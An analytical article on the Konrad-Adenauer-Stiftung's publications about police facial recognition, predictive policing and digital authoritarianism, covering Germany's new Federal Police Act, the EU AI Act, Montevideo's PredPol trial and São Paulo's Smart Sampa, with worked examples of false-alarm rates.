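# The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung on AI surveillance, facial recognition and digital authoritarianism

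## The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung and its work on state surveillance

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS) is a German political foundation close to the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), the country's main centre-right party. German political foundations are legally separate from the parties they are close to, are funded mainly by public money, and do civic education, policy research and work abroad. KAS grew out of a Society for Christian Democratic Educational Work that dates from 1955, and has been named after Konrad Adenauer, the first Federal Chancellor, since 1964. Its departments and foreign offices have published papers and held discussions on how states use artificial intelligence to watch people. The subjects include police facial recognition in Germany, crime-fighting technology in Latin America, data collection in Asian cities and Chinese surveillance exports. Outside authors wrote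 much of this material, so it may not represent KAS's own views.

### Party, money and independence

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS) describes itself on its *About Us* page as politically affiliated with the CDU but "financially and organisationally independent". Despite its name, KAS is legally a registered association, not a foundation. Its statutes limit it to 55 members, who pursue non-profit aims "based on a Christian Democratic vision". KAS is independent on paper, since the members elect the board and the statutes give the CDU no right to appoint anyone to it.

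The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS) and the CDU share senior people. According to the foundation's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024* (2024), its board at the end of that year included the CDU's chairman, Friedrich Merz, who became Federal Chancellor a few months later, and the party's general secretary, Carsten Linnemann. Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, a former CDU leader and defence minister, sat on the same board and has chaired the foundation since January 2026. Two state interior ministers are more relevant to surveillance, because Germany's sixteen states are responsible for most policing and their interior ministers are in charge of it. Tamara Zieschang, interior minister of Saxony-Anhalt, was a deputy chair of KAS, and Herbert Reul, her counterpart in North Rhine-Westphalia, was a member of the association. These ties don't show that a minister shaped any paper, but they do mean that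 some of the people who govern the foundation also answer for police forces that might use the technology.

Nearly all of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's (KAS) money is public. In 2023 the federal government gave it €203.8 million, while private donations came to about €250,000. International cooperation took €119.2 million, more than three quarters of project spending. By KAS's own account, project grants made up 78 per cent of its income in its 2017 budget and paid for scholarships and work abroad, among other things. A general grant made up another 21.7 per cent and paid for seminars, research, publications and salaries. The Federal Interior Ministry handles the general grant and also oversees the Federal Police, which is slightly awkward for a body that publishes on police technology, though the ministry does not decide how much KAS gets. Parliament's budget committee sets the sums and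 divides them among the foundations by a formula. The formula in the KAS account gave it 29.57 per cent, just behind the Social Democrats' Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung.

The Federal Constitutional Court accepted general grants of this kind in 1986, on the condition that the foundations be independent in law and in fact, work autonomously and with an open mind, and keep a proper distance from their parties. Since December 2023, the funding has also been governed by a dedicated law, the Stiftungsfinanzierungsgesetz. DSi's *Blackbox Auslandsarbeit parteinaher Stiftungen* (2024), a critique from the research institute of the German taxpayers' association, objects that the law covers only the foundations' domestic work and the general grants, although the focus of their activity has shifted abroad since the 1960s. A taxpayers' lobby can be expected to look for such gaps, but KAS's own accounts support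 the point about where the money goes. KAS's Latin American and Asian papers come from its foreign operations.

The annual report of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS) counts about 100 offices abroad and projects in more than 120 countries, while the *About us* page for one of its foreign offices gives 111 offices in 80 countries. German development policy calls the places where such projects run "partner countries". The phrase describes a working relationship and does not imply approval of the government in power. KAS cooperates with state institutions and local civil society groups, and says that dialogue with like-minded parties is especially important in Mexico and Costa Rica. A "partner" may therefore be the ministry that buys a camera network or the lawyers who challenge it in court, and a recommendation to "partner countries" does not specify which of them should act.

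### Who writes, and whether KAS agrees

KAS works on surveillance through four main channels, and they differ in how far they commit the foundation.

The analysis department in Berlin comes closest to speaking officially for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS). The foundation's *Publications* catalogue, which has more than 950 entries, sorts papers into series, and the series is a fair guide to how far a paper represents the foundation's position. *Facts and Findings* sets out "important positions of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung", along with recommendations. *Monitor* is less official and gives the perspective of KAS experts on one topic. Interviews and panel events, such as the 2020 discussion of German police use of facial recognition, present the speakers' own views.

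*International Reports*, in German *Auslandsinformationen*, is the foundation's foreign policy magazine. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *International Reports and Communication* page, it comes from the division for European and international cooperation and appears four times a year. Experts in Berlin and in the foreign offices write for it. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *About Us* page for the magazine states that articles "do not necessarily reflect the views of the editorial team". This disclaimer covers only the editors, not the foundation. An article is best read as the informed opinion of its author, who is often on the staff.

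The Rule of Law Programme Asia, which works from Singapore, relies more on outsiders. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Publications* list for the programme has 55 titles, and none of the ten recent ones at the top is mainly about surveillance. The programme's work on AI tends to focus on the courts. One report, by Nydia Remolina, Jameela Sahiba and Kuan-wei Chen, maps how judges in Singapore, India and Taiwan use AI. Another, on online safety and human rights in India, was produced jointly with an organisation called The Dialogue. A 2026 study of civic space in five Asian countries comes closest to surveillance, since it covers security legislation and digital governance. It repeatedly finds a gap between legal rights and what happens in practice. The programme also does diplomatic work, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reports that it hosted a German delegation, led by a state digital minister,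 at India's AI summit in 2026. Data collection in Asian cities is thus one topic in a broad legal programme. Where such a report has named outside authors, its arguments are theirs unless KAS endorses them.

*Diálogo Político* is the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's (KAS) Latin American channel. Its name and web address do not identify its owner, but KAS describes it as a platform for spreading the ideas of its regional programme on political parties and democracy in Latin America. In *El futuro de los partidos* (2021), a Diálogo Político special issue on political parties, the programme says it offers a platform for debate among democratic parties in Latin America and Europe. Authors alone are responsible for their texts. For instance, Gustavo Flores-Macías, a professor at Cornell University, and Bárbara Hernández Cantú, an independent researcher, wrote Diálogo Político's *Artificial Intelligence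 and Public Safety in Latin American Democracies*.

### What the foundation says about AI in its own name

In its own statements on digital technology, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS) focuses mostly on economics. Its *Digitalisation* page names "strengthening the competitiveness of Germany and Europe" as a primary goal and treats data as a resource with enormous economic potential. The page describes AI as a tool that finds patterns in large amounts of data and supports decisions. KAS also promises to illustrate the "political and ethical implications", and its concerns include the effect of digitalisation on democracy and on how people form opinions. It has a series on AI and human rights, whose stated purpose is to show how AI helps individuals claim their rights.

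The general policy text does not mention state surveillance. This is a little surprising, because pattern-finding in large amounts of data is what a police camera network does. The closest thing on the page is a calendar entry for an evening event in Thuringia in November 2026, titled "Die KI-Welt 2035! Arbeitslos, überwacht, glücklich?" (unemployed, under surveillance, happy?).

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) repeats three of the foundation's guiding themes, the first of which is "freedom needs security", and adds economic growth for the coming year. KAS does not use the security theme there to argue for more police cameras, though it could. In the 2024 report, the articles under that heading concerned India, West Africa and instability in Europe's neighbourhood. The foundation's general statements commit it to liberal democracy and to making good use of AI, but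 they do not specify what surveillance of citizens it would accept, so any answer has to come from the specific papers.

### How facial recognition works

Those papers assume that the reader knows roughly what facial recognition does. Flores-Macías and Hernández Cantú, in Diálogo Político, explain in one sentence that such systems capture a person's facial features and sort through potentially millions of possibilities "to establish a suspect's identity". "Establish" is too strong, because the software produces a score and somebody has to decide how high it must be to count as a match.

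The process begins with detection, in which software scans an image and marks the regions that look like faces. The software may miss a face that is too small, covered or turned away, and no later step can recover it. It then crops and straightens each detected face so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions.

Next, a neural network (a program that has learned from a very large number of example photographs) turns the cropped face into a list of numbers of fixed length, often several hundred. Training adjusts the network until photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. The individual numbers do not correspond to everyday features such as the width of the nose.

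The system then compares lists. A common measure of how alike two lists *a* and *b* are is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score *s* is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is usually much lower for two strangers. The operator sets a threshold *t*, and the system reports a match when *s* is at least *t*.

Facial recognition can be used for verification or identification. Verification confirms one identity, as when a passport gate compares a traveller's face only with the photograph in the passport. Identification searches for a match among many stored faces. Police can do this after an event, using a still from a crime scene, or as a camera records passers-by. The second practice is live facial recognition, which EU law calls real-time remote biometric identification.

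The policy question is where to set the threshold. Two pictures of the same person never give identical lists, since light, angle, age and image quality all change the result. A wanted man who looks down at his phone may score lower than a stranger who resembles him. The scores of true and false pairs overlap, so any threshold in the overlap misidentifies some people or misses them. Lowering the threshold matches more wanted people whose pictures were poor, but also more lookalikes.

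Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and 50 of them are on a watch list. The figures below are invented for illustration. The false alarm rate is the share of people not on the list whom the system reports as a match.

| Threshold | Wanted people found | False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 of 50 | 0.01% | about 10 | 75% |
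| Medium | 40 of 50 | 0.1% | about 100 | 29% |
| Low | 45 of 50 | 1% | about 1,000 | 4% |

Lowering the threshold from the high setting to the low one finds 15 more wanted people but also flags roughly 990 more people whom nobody is looking for. At the low setting, about 24 of every 25 alerts are wrong even though the false alarm rate is only 1 per cent, because that rate applies to the very large number of people in the station who are not on the list.

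A longer list also produces more false alarms. If the software wrongly matches two strangers with probability *f* and the list holds *N* faces, an innocent passer-by triggers at least one alarm with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N, assuming the comparisons are independent. This is close to N × f when N × f is small. With f at one in a million, a list of 1,000 faces gives a false alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent, and a list of 10,000 gives about 1 per cent. A police force that adds minor offenders to a list of terrorism suspects will raise the number of false alarms even if the software stays the same.

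Better software helps because it separates the two sets of scores more clearly, allowing more hits at the same false alarm rate. Having an officer check each alert before stopping anyone also helps, though it takes staff time. A government still has to decide how many false alarms to accept in exchange for more hits. A thousand may be bearable during a one-day hunt for a bomber but very hard to defend as a daily routine for catching shoplifters.

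### Digital authoritarianism and three claims about it

Digital authoritarianism is the use of digital technology by a government to watch, censor or control people in order to keep power. The definition depends on the government's purpose, which is much harder to observe than its equipment. A camera network that finds stolen cars doesn't meet the definition, but it would if officials used it to follow opposition politicians. The term can also apply to elected governments, which can do some of this and still face real elections.

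Writing on the subject often runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that autocracies use digital technology to watch or censor people for political ends. Supporting it requires evidence of a government doing so. Flores-Macías and Hernández Cantú make this kind of claim in passing when they mention China as a regime that monitors lawful activity.

Another claim is that China sells surveillance tools abroad, for example as safe city systems, which are packages of cameras, analysis software and a command centre. The evidence consists of contracts, loans and shipments, which show who supplied what but very little about how the buyer used it.

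The most ambitious claim is that governments that buy China's cameras also adopt its way of governing. To support this, one would have to show that a government's conduct changed after the purchase and would not have changed in the same way with equipment from another country. That is hard to show because governments that already want to spy on their critics have more reason to buy surveillance systems, so repression and Chinese equipment could occur together even if the equipment changed nothing.

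The claims are easy to confuse in Ecuador's case. The Diálogo Político article cites reports that the country's intelligence agency used ECU-911, a crime surveillance system from China, to spy on journalists and politicians. If the reports are right, China supplied the system and an elected government abused it. They do not show that Ecuador's officials learned the abuse from China, or that they would have behaved better with American cameras. The same article describes police in Montevideo using crime-prediction software from Los Angeles, which likewise does not show that Uruguay has adopted an American style of government.

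## Facial recognition by German police

On 17 June 2020, KAS brought politicians, engineers and lawyers together by video for a breakfast discussion of police facial recognition. According to the programme, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Innenpolitisches Frühstücksgespräch „Polizeiliche Gesichtserkennung“* (2020), Thorsten Frei and the head of the foundation's analysis department opened the meeting, and Mathias Middelberg closed it. Frei was then a deputy chairman of the joint group that the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, form in the Bundestag (the federal parliament), and Middelberg was the group's spokesman on domestic policy.

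In between, two technical speakers shared twenty minutes: Florian Gallwitz, a computer scientist from Nuremberg, and Leonid Scharf of the Federal Police, the technical manager of a facial recognition trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station. Two public law academics, Andreas Kulick, then at Cologne, and Klaus Ferdinand Gärditz of Bonn, had the next twenty minutes. Thirty-five minutes of discussion followed.

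The programme states no positions and only indicates whom KAS wanted politicians to hear. The named speakers included the manager of the police trial but nobody from a data protection authority or a civil liberties group. Academics can be as critical as campaigners, so the list doesn't establish how balanced the morning was.

### The Südkreuz trial and the problem of rare targets

Scharf's project tested facial recognition on the public at a working railway station. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (2025), a critique from a group that campaigns against biometric surveillance, says the trial wrongly flagged about one person in every 200, or 600 false alarms a day. Those figures imply about 120,000 passers-by a day.

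AlgorithmWatch gives neither the hit rate nor the length of the watch list, so the figure does not apply to a police operation with a different threshold or list.

The deeper difficulty is that wanted people are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100,000 people pass the cameras and 10 of them are wanted. The system finds 80 per cent of the wanted people and has a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. It then produces 8 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 7 per cent of alarms are right. In general, with *n* passers-by, *w* of them wanted, a hit rate *h* and a false alarm rate *f*:

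share of alarms that are correct = hw / (hw + f(n − w))

The medium threshold in the earlier table had the same hit rate and false alarm rate, yet 29 per cent of its alerts were correct. The only difference is that the earlier station had 50 wanted people in it and this one has 10. With the false alarm rate that AlgorithmWatch reports for Südkreuz, the share of correct alerts in this example would drop to under 2 per cent.

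The police reasonably reply that an alarm does not lead straight to an arrest, because officers first compare the two pictures and discard the obvious mistakes. In the example, if two officers check each alarm separately and each wrongly confirms one lookalike in ten, both will confirm about one in a hundred, reducing a hundred false alarms to one wrongful stop. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the officers' mistakes are independent. Both officers see the same two photographs, and a stranger similar enough to fool the software and one officer is more likely than average to fool the other. The police would also need enough staff for 216 checks a day in this example.

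Human checking can make false alarms tolerable for most of the people wrongly flagged, but it has to work every time to prevent wrongful detentions like those in Argentina. It does not address the other complaint, that finding ten people requires scanning the faces of everyone in the station.

### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans the police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. The police can use an exception only if their member state writes it into national law. Germany has now done so for the Federal Police, the force responsible for borders, railway stations and airports, but its law allows less than the AI Act permits. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), the interior committee's report on the new Federal Police Act, contains the clause and the reasons for it.

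| Purpose the AI Act permits | Federal Police Act |
|---|---|
| Finding specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing persons | Yes, but missing persons only if they face an urgent danger to life or serious harm to health |
| Averting a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack | Yes, for urgent danger to a person's life or to the security of the state, and for people whom the police expect to commit terrorist offences |
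| Finding suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years | No equivalent |

The last row matters most because it means the police could not put a man on the watch list only because he is wanted for a murder he committed years ago. They would have to show that he is an urgent danger to somebody now. However, the German text may go further than the AI Act by listing the security of the state as a ground, since the Act's exceptions do not mention it as such. A court might have to read that ground narrowly to keep it within the exceptions.

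The AI Act classes any remote biometric identification it does not ban as high-risk, including searches of stored footage. High-risk systems must meet requirements on testing, accuracy and human oversight, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed these requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. The Federal Police could therefore start using live identification before the requirements apply.

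### The new Federal Police Act

The existing act dates largely from 1994, and replacing it took several attempts. Schwarzwälder Bote's *Reform des Bundespolizeigesetzes* reports that one reform failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, in 2021, and another failed when the governing coalition collapsed in 2024.

The third attempt nearly failed over the number of members present. The act needed the votes of a majority of all members, or 316. On 10 July 2026 the Bundestag approved the bill in a standing vote without counting. Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police* relays a claim by the investigative outlet Correctiv that video showed fewer than 316 members in the room. The Bundestag repeated the final vote on 25 September, with 322 in favour, 134 against and 118 abstentions, according to abgeordnetenwatch's voting record,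 *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*. The Bundesrat agreed on the same day, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) reported. The act then still needed the Federal President's signature and publication before it could take force.

The government's bill did not include live facial recognition. The CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats added it on 8 July, after the interior committee's expert hearing in January and two days before the first vote.

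The clause is fairly strict. The police may search only for people covered by a court order, which must specify the place, the duration and the product to be used. An order lasts at most 72 hours. In an emergency, senior police officials can issue one, but they must apply to a court within 24 hours, and the order lapses if the court does not confirm it in time. Two officers trained in the risks of AI must check each match separately, or one if there is no time for two.

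The watch list must be a separate file with no connection to other police databases. It holds photographs, the lists of numbers that the software computes from them, an anonymised reason for the search and any safety warnings for officers, such as that the person is armed. The system can therefore report a match at a particular station without giving a name. It may use only live pictures, not recordings, and officers may not keep the data from a match they reject.

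The police must run the comparison themselves and may not send the data abroad. They may use only systems provided by a body from the EU or an associated Schengen state. This appears to exclude Chinese and American vendors, although the wording covers only who provides the system, not where all its components come from.

These rules reduce the expected number of false alarms. At the one-in-a-million error rate used earlier, a list of ten people produces about one false alarm per 100,000 passers-by. The Südkreuz figure of 600 false alarms a day is therefore a poor forecast of this clause's effects, and critics who cite it against the new act have a weak argument. But on most days nobody on such a short list will be in the station, so any alarm will be false.

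The list may not stay short, because the clause sets no maximum number of people and no limit on how often a court may renew an order. The main safeguard against the list growing is the judge, who decides without hearing the person concerned.

The act requires the police to record how many matches were false, and to report each application and the court's decision to the federal data protection commissioner and the AI supervisory authority. Together with a scientific institution, they must also evaluate how well the system works and how it affects basic rights, but the evaluation period starts only two years after a system goes into operation. The police must notify the person they were looking for, but the act does not require them to notify a passer-by whom the software wrongly flagged, so someone whose match the officers discarded will probably never know.

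### The argument over security and rights

Dobrindt (2026), the federal interior minister and a CSU member, made the case for the act in the July debate in *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*. He argued that freedom is unthinkable without mobility and that the state must therefore protect stations and airports. He expected the technology to identify people in danger, spot armed fights on platforms early and help the police take terrorists off the streets. He considered the Greens' claim that live recognition adds no security feeble.

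Part of this argument concerns a different tool. Detecting fights falls under a neighbouring clause of the act, which allows software to look for suspicious movements, weapons and people on the tracks but forbids using biometric data to identify anyone for that purpose. The crime figures also do little to support live facial recognition. In a resolution accompanying the act, the Bundestag's interior committee cited more than 5,600 violent offences on trains and at stations in 2025, along with theft, robbery and vandalism, but hardly any of these would justify putting a face on the watch list. The case for live recognition has to rest on rare emergencies, such as a kidnapped child or a known attacker on his way to a target. It is quite strong for those, because a few minutes can matter a great deal and the police already know whom they are looking for. Dobrindt gave no estimate of how often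 such emergencies happen.

In a motion to the Bundestag, the Greens accept that software which recognises a brawl or a mass panic may be useful, but ask for an independent study of its value first (Mihalic, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026, *Entschließungsantrag*). They want to rule out all biometric identification in public spaces, whether live or after the event, because they think it raises serious constitutional problems and disproportionately restricts basic rights.

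The motion asserts this more than it argues for it. AlgorithmWatch gives the missing argument that people who expect the state to identify them may stay away from demonstrations, and journalists' sources may stop talking. It also points to Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government planned to use facial recognition to identify and prosecute people who took part in Budapest's Pride parade. Searching for a kidnapper under a German court order is very different. But the cameras and software would be much the same, and the two uses are separated by a law that a majority of 316 Bundestag members can change. The main disagreement is whether that law is enough protection, and better software will not resolve it.

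### Searching the internet for a face

The objection that the police lack a legal basis used to apply to live facial recognition as well. The new act largely removes that objection for the Federal Police, though the Constitutional Court could still rule otherwise. The lack of a legal basis remains a serious problem for another of the governing coalition's plans, which would let security authorities compare a suspect's photograph with pictures on the public internet.

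The Bundestag's *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), a paper by parliament's research services, explains that until then the police could compare such photographs only with their own databases. Private companies such as PimEyes and Clearview AI already search the internet by face, which European data protection authorities consider unlawful. The AI Act bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted collection of face images from the internet or surveillance footage.

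AlgorithmWatch commissioned the information scientist Dirk Lewandowski to examine whether the police could search the internet for a suspect's face without building a database. He concluded that this was not practical. A program could in theory visit websites one by one, download each picture, compare it with the suspect's and delete it, but the search would take months or years, by which time much of the internet would have changed. Restricting it to a few platforms would still leave billions of pictures. Using an ordinary image search engine to narrow the search would also fail, because such engines find similar words, colours and shapes, which do not show whether two faces match.

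AlgorithmWatch had an obvious interest in this result, but the Bundestag's researchers asked three more experts, who agreed on all the main points, so the technical finding looks solid. They did raise one possible way round the ban: collecting pictures in a targeted way from selected sources. The legal dispute is therefore largely about the word "untargeted". The plan may survive if a search limited to certain platforms counts as targeted, but otherwise that seems unlikely.

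heise online's *Study*, a news report on Lewandowski's findings, quotes several people who expect the plan to fail. Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, warned that it could end up before the Constitutional Court, and Simone Ruf of the Society for Civil Rights, a litigation group, thought it very likely that the matching would not survive there. The report's headline concerns live recognition by police, which is a little misleading. Lewandowski's argument does not touch a camera system that compares passers-by with a short list of photographs the police already hold.

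### The states

Several German states have acted on their own. Drawing on the news site Netzpolitik, Logan reports in *New German CCTV will use facial recognition and behaviour analysis* that the authorities in Frankfurt already use cameras with facial recognition and that Hamburg adopted live identification in 2025. Lower Saxony, Saxony, Schleswig-Holstein, Hesse and Thuringia have suitable laws or are working on them.

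For eight years, Mannheim, in Baden-Württemberg, has tested camera software that analyses behaviour. It is due to become the first German city to combine this with facial recognition, on the same cameras. The Greens in the Bundestag want to keep the two tools apart, but in Baden-Württemberg a coalition of the Greens and the CDU plans to combine them. Logan also reports that the coalition wants to let the police compare faces with pictures online, and that its leading ministers intend to lift the rule that confines such cameras to places with higher crime rates.

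## AI policing in Latin America and data collection in Asian cities

Germany's new act limits live facial recognition to a few people who pose or face an urgent danger, while São Paulo uses the technology to look for anyone with an outstanding arrest warrant, including parents who owe child support. *Inteligencia artificial y seguridad pública en las democracias latinoamericanas* (Flores-Macías and Hernández, 2025) includes São Paulo's system among its cases. The article appeared in *Democracia artificial*, an issue of KAS's Latin American journal Diálogo Político on AI and democracy. The English version is a machine translation of the Spanish original.

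Their case for the tools starts from the region's violence. Latin America has about 8 per cent of the world's people and about 30 per cent of its homicides. National rates run from roughly 4.5 homicides per 100,000 people in Chile to 44 in Ecuador, and some places within countries have far higher rates. An overstretched police force could use software to search camera footage for a suspect, find patterns in crime records or sort digital evidence. The public wants results quickly, so governments buy the tools before they have laws on privacy, purchasing or upkeep. The authors still see great promise in the technology but want governments to introduce it more cautiously and under firmer rules.

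Cote-Muñoz gives a harsher account of the same pressure in *AI in Latin America*, arguing that AI appeals to leaders because it projects an image of control and lets them avoid the slow work of reforming institutions. Either account explains why governments buy the tools, but not whether the tools reduce crime.

### The evidence for the authors' optimism

Flores-Macías and Hernández call several examples encouraging, but most of their evidence concerns how widely governments have adopted a tool. Colombia's National Police hired Amazon Web Services to combine its crime data and used XCrime, an app from the company Nuvu, to predict offences. The sources cited for this are customer success stories that Amazon and Nuvu published. Tlajomulco, a municipality in the Mexican state of Jalisco, has 564 cameras that recognise faces and read number plates. In Chile, an app from the insurers' association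 lets a phone read number plates and check them against a list of stolen cars, and it spread from 60 municipalities to 345 in 2022. Flores-Macías and Hernández give no figures on whether crime fell in any of these places.

The Chilean app is still probably the best of them, because it looks for cars rather than people and an officer can check a match by reading the plate.

The results that are reported are mostly bad. Bogotá spent US$11 million on a system to identify and predict crime, but an estimated 22 per cent of its cameras did not work properly, and critics worried that the city had too few officers to act on the information. The bus network and the city's camera command centre also ran different software, which made it harder to share information. In Benito Juárez, a borough of Mexico City, residents complained that cameras in the Blindar Benito Juárez programme were not recording,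 so victims struggled to present evidence. More advanced software would not fix these failures of maintenance and staffing.

The authors also see little public opposition. They cite a 2023 Ipsos survey in which 73 per cent of Mexicans and 57 per cent of Argentines agreed that AI products and services bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 54 per cent worldwide. But the questions they cite were about AI in general, and a person who likes a translation app can still object to facial recognition cameras.

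One of their political examples is weaker than it looks in English. In the translation on Diálogo Político's website, Mexico's centre-right presidential candidate in 2024 is "all in" on technology and AI, but in the Spanish original she says "inteligencia", which could just as well mean police intelligence.

### Predictive policing in Montevideo

Predictive policing software uses past crime data to estimate where crime is likely or who is likely to commit it. Montevideo's police adopted one such program, PredPol, in 2016. It used the type, place and time of past offences to map where to expect the next ones. The government dropped it after finding no difference between the zones that used it and those that did not. This is the only case in the article with such a comparison.

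Flores-Macías and Hernández write that PredPol helped the police to deploy faster and deal with crime preventively, but they then report a trial that found "no difference", which undercuts this claim. The result doesn't prove that the software was useless, since a small or short trial can miss a modest effect, and they do not give the trial's size or length. This negative result is still the best evidence in the article on whether any of these tools works.

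They also put PredPol's cost at US$140 million a year, a figure that is very hard to believe and best ignored. According to AFP's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026), São Paulo pays about US$2 million a month for a system with 40,000 cameras. If the PredPol figure were right, Montevideo would have paid almost six times as much a year for software that draws maps.

Critics of PredPol worried about a feedback loop. The software learns from police records, which depend partly on where the police have been. If officers patrol one district more, they find more offences there, the records make the district look more dangerous, and the software sends officers back.

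A small invented example shows how far this can go. Districts A and B each have 100 offences a month. Residents report 30 per cent of offences wherever they happen, and patrols discover another 20 per cent in the district they patrol. The software sends every patrol to the district with the most offences on record so far. If λ is the true number of offences in a district, and *p* is 1 where the patrols go and 0 elsewhere, then:

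recorded offences per month = λ(0.3 + 0.2p)

Suppose district A starts with 55 offences on record and district B with 50, a gap that could be chance. Police send their patrols to A, and then record 50 offences a month there and 30 in B. After a year A has 655 offences on record and B has 410. Recorded crime is 60 per cent higher in A, although the two districts are equally dangerous.

The loop can also hide a real difference in crime. If B had 160 offences a month and A still had 100, B would add only 48 to the records and A would add 50, so the patrols would never move.

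The loop is stronger when patrols discover more of the recorded crime themselves. Police find most drug offences by looking for them, so the effect there could be large. Owners tend to report a stolen car wherever the patrols are, so car theft should distort the map much less. A police force can weaken the loop by giving the software only the offences that residents report, but this introduces another bias because people who distrust the police report less.

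Flores-Macías and Hernández present the loop as a risk but give no evidence that it occurred in Montevideo. The authorities there would have had difficulty finding out, because the company did not give them access to the algorithm.

### São Paulo's Smart Sampa since 2024

When Flores-Macías and Hernández were writing, São Paulo planned to have about 20,000 cameras in its Smart Sampa programme by the end of 2024. It had 40,000 by September 2025, according to the city government's second transparency report, *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*. Half of them belong to businesses, blocks of flats and private homes.

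The system compares faces with pictures of wanted and missing people. Under the city's procedure, staff check every alert before the municipal guard stops anyone. Between 22 May and 22 November 2025, alerts led to 1,334 stops.

| What happened to the person | People | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested on an active warrant | 1,198 | 89.8% |
| Taken to a police station and released: warrant no longer valid | 88 | 6.6% |
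| Taken to a police station and released: face wrongly matched | 36 | 2.7% |
| Taken to a police station and released: error in the person's records | 5 | 0.4% |
| Released on the spot after proving identity | 7 | 0.5% |

Nine in ten stops led to a correct arrest, which is much better than the share of correct alarms in the earlier station examples. But the comparison overstates the software's accuracy, because staff had already discarded the obvious mistakes before these stops. The 2.7 per cent is not a false alarm rate, because calculating one would require the number of innocent people the cameras scanned. The table shows that human checking let at least 36 wrong matches through in six months.

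The city raised the minimum similarity score for a match from 90 to 92 per cent after its first half-year of data, and credits the change with far fewer false matches. The score measures how alike two faces are, not the probability that the match is right. AFP counted at least 59 people in the programme's first year whom police released because the system had misidentified them. If that figure is the sum of the city's two half-yearly reports, wrong matches rose from 23 in the first period to 36 in the second. The higher threshold may still have helped, since the number of cameras nearly doubled over the year.

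The city maintains that errors in facial recognition put nobody in prison, but AFP describes an 80-year-old retiree who spent hours under arrest in December 2025 because Smart Sampa had confused him with a rapist.

Outdated warrants led to more than twice as many wrongful detentions as mistaken face matches, both in the table and in AFP's count for the year. In one case, armed police burst into a therapy session at a mental health centre and handcuffed a patient whose warrant was no longer valid. The city blames the courts, which maintain the national warrant database, and argues that police must take the person in to get the entry corrected. But police at the station found these mistakes by looking up the case file, and perhaps someone could do that before detaining a person who is not dangerous. Half of the 88 outdated warrants were for child support.

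In an Argentine case described in Diálogo Político, police jailed an innocent man for six days because they had entered the wrong details for a suspect, an error that a more accurate algorithm would not have prevented.

Of Smart Sampa's 1,198 arrests, 59, or about one in twenty, were for homicide, femicide or robbery ending in death, the crimes that make the case for it so persuasive. The city classed 595 as "other". A critical report co-written by Amarilis Costa, who directs a network of lawyers called Liberdade, found that nearly all the people in that group owed child support. Costa calls this "civil control". Finding dozens of people whom the courts want for killings is plainly useful, but the city could do it with a much shorter watch list, which would produce fewer false matches.

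City officials point to a fall of nearly 15 per cent in robberies in 2025. The cameras may have contributed, but it is impossible to separate their effect from that of other changes that year using only a citywide figure. São Paulo could have learned more about their effect by installing them in some districts first and comparing those with similar districts that did not have them yet, much as Montevideo compared its zones.

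Critics expected the system to put black and poor people in prison more often. The available figures cannot show whether it has. Skin colour is missing for 592 of the 1,198 people arrested, and even a complete count of arrests would not show whether the software makes more mistakes with black faces. To find that out, the city would have to compare the number of wrong matches in each group with the number of innocent people in that group whom the cameras scanned.

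### Safeguards for buying and using the tools

In Mexico City, the boroughs of Benito Juárez and Álvaro Obregón have faced allegations of inflated camera prices. Flores-Macías and Hernández report that a camera worth around MX$2,700 (US$159) by one estimate was budgeted at MX$35,000 (about US$2,000), about thirteen times as much. The newspaper story they cite is about Álvaro Obregón's budget, so the price may not apply to Benito Juárez. The larger sum might also cover installation, storage and repairs. A government could settle such questions by publishing each contract with its unit prices and what they include.

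Flores-Macías and Hernández cite the digital rights group Access Now, which found that some foreign suppliers in the region denied selling surveillance tools, changed their account of what the tools were for or said the users were responsible. A contract could assign that responsibility in advance. It could also tie payment to working cameras, which would have given Bogotá's suppliers a reason to repair theirs, and give independent auditors access to the algorithm, which Montevideo lacked.

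The authors recommend solid legal frameworks that balance innovation with human rights, but this advice is so general that few governments would disagree with it. Brazil has been considering two bills, one with few restrictions and one that sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does, and supporters of either could claim that it strikes the right balance. A useful law would have to specify who may be on a watch list, who approves the search, how long it lasts and what happens to a passer-by's data. Germany's act specifies most of these things.

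Privacy notices are a much weaker protection, because a notice in an app does not protect pedestrians who never installed the app. Users of the Blindar Benito Juárez app rightly complained that it had no privacy notice.

In *Artificial Democracy*, their introduction to the issue, Grundberger and Steffen write that democracy's legitimacy depends on transparent decisions and accountability. A secret algorithm that directs patrols would fail that standard, though they were not writing about police software in particular. São Paulo's half-yearly reports come closer to meeting it. AFP could count the wrongful detentions because the city had published them.

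### Mass data sharing in Asian cities

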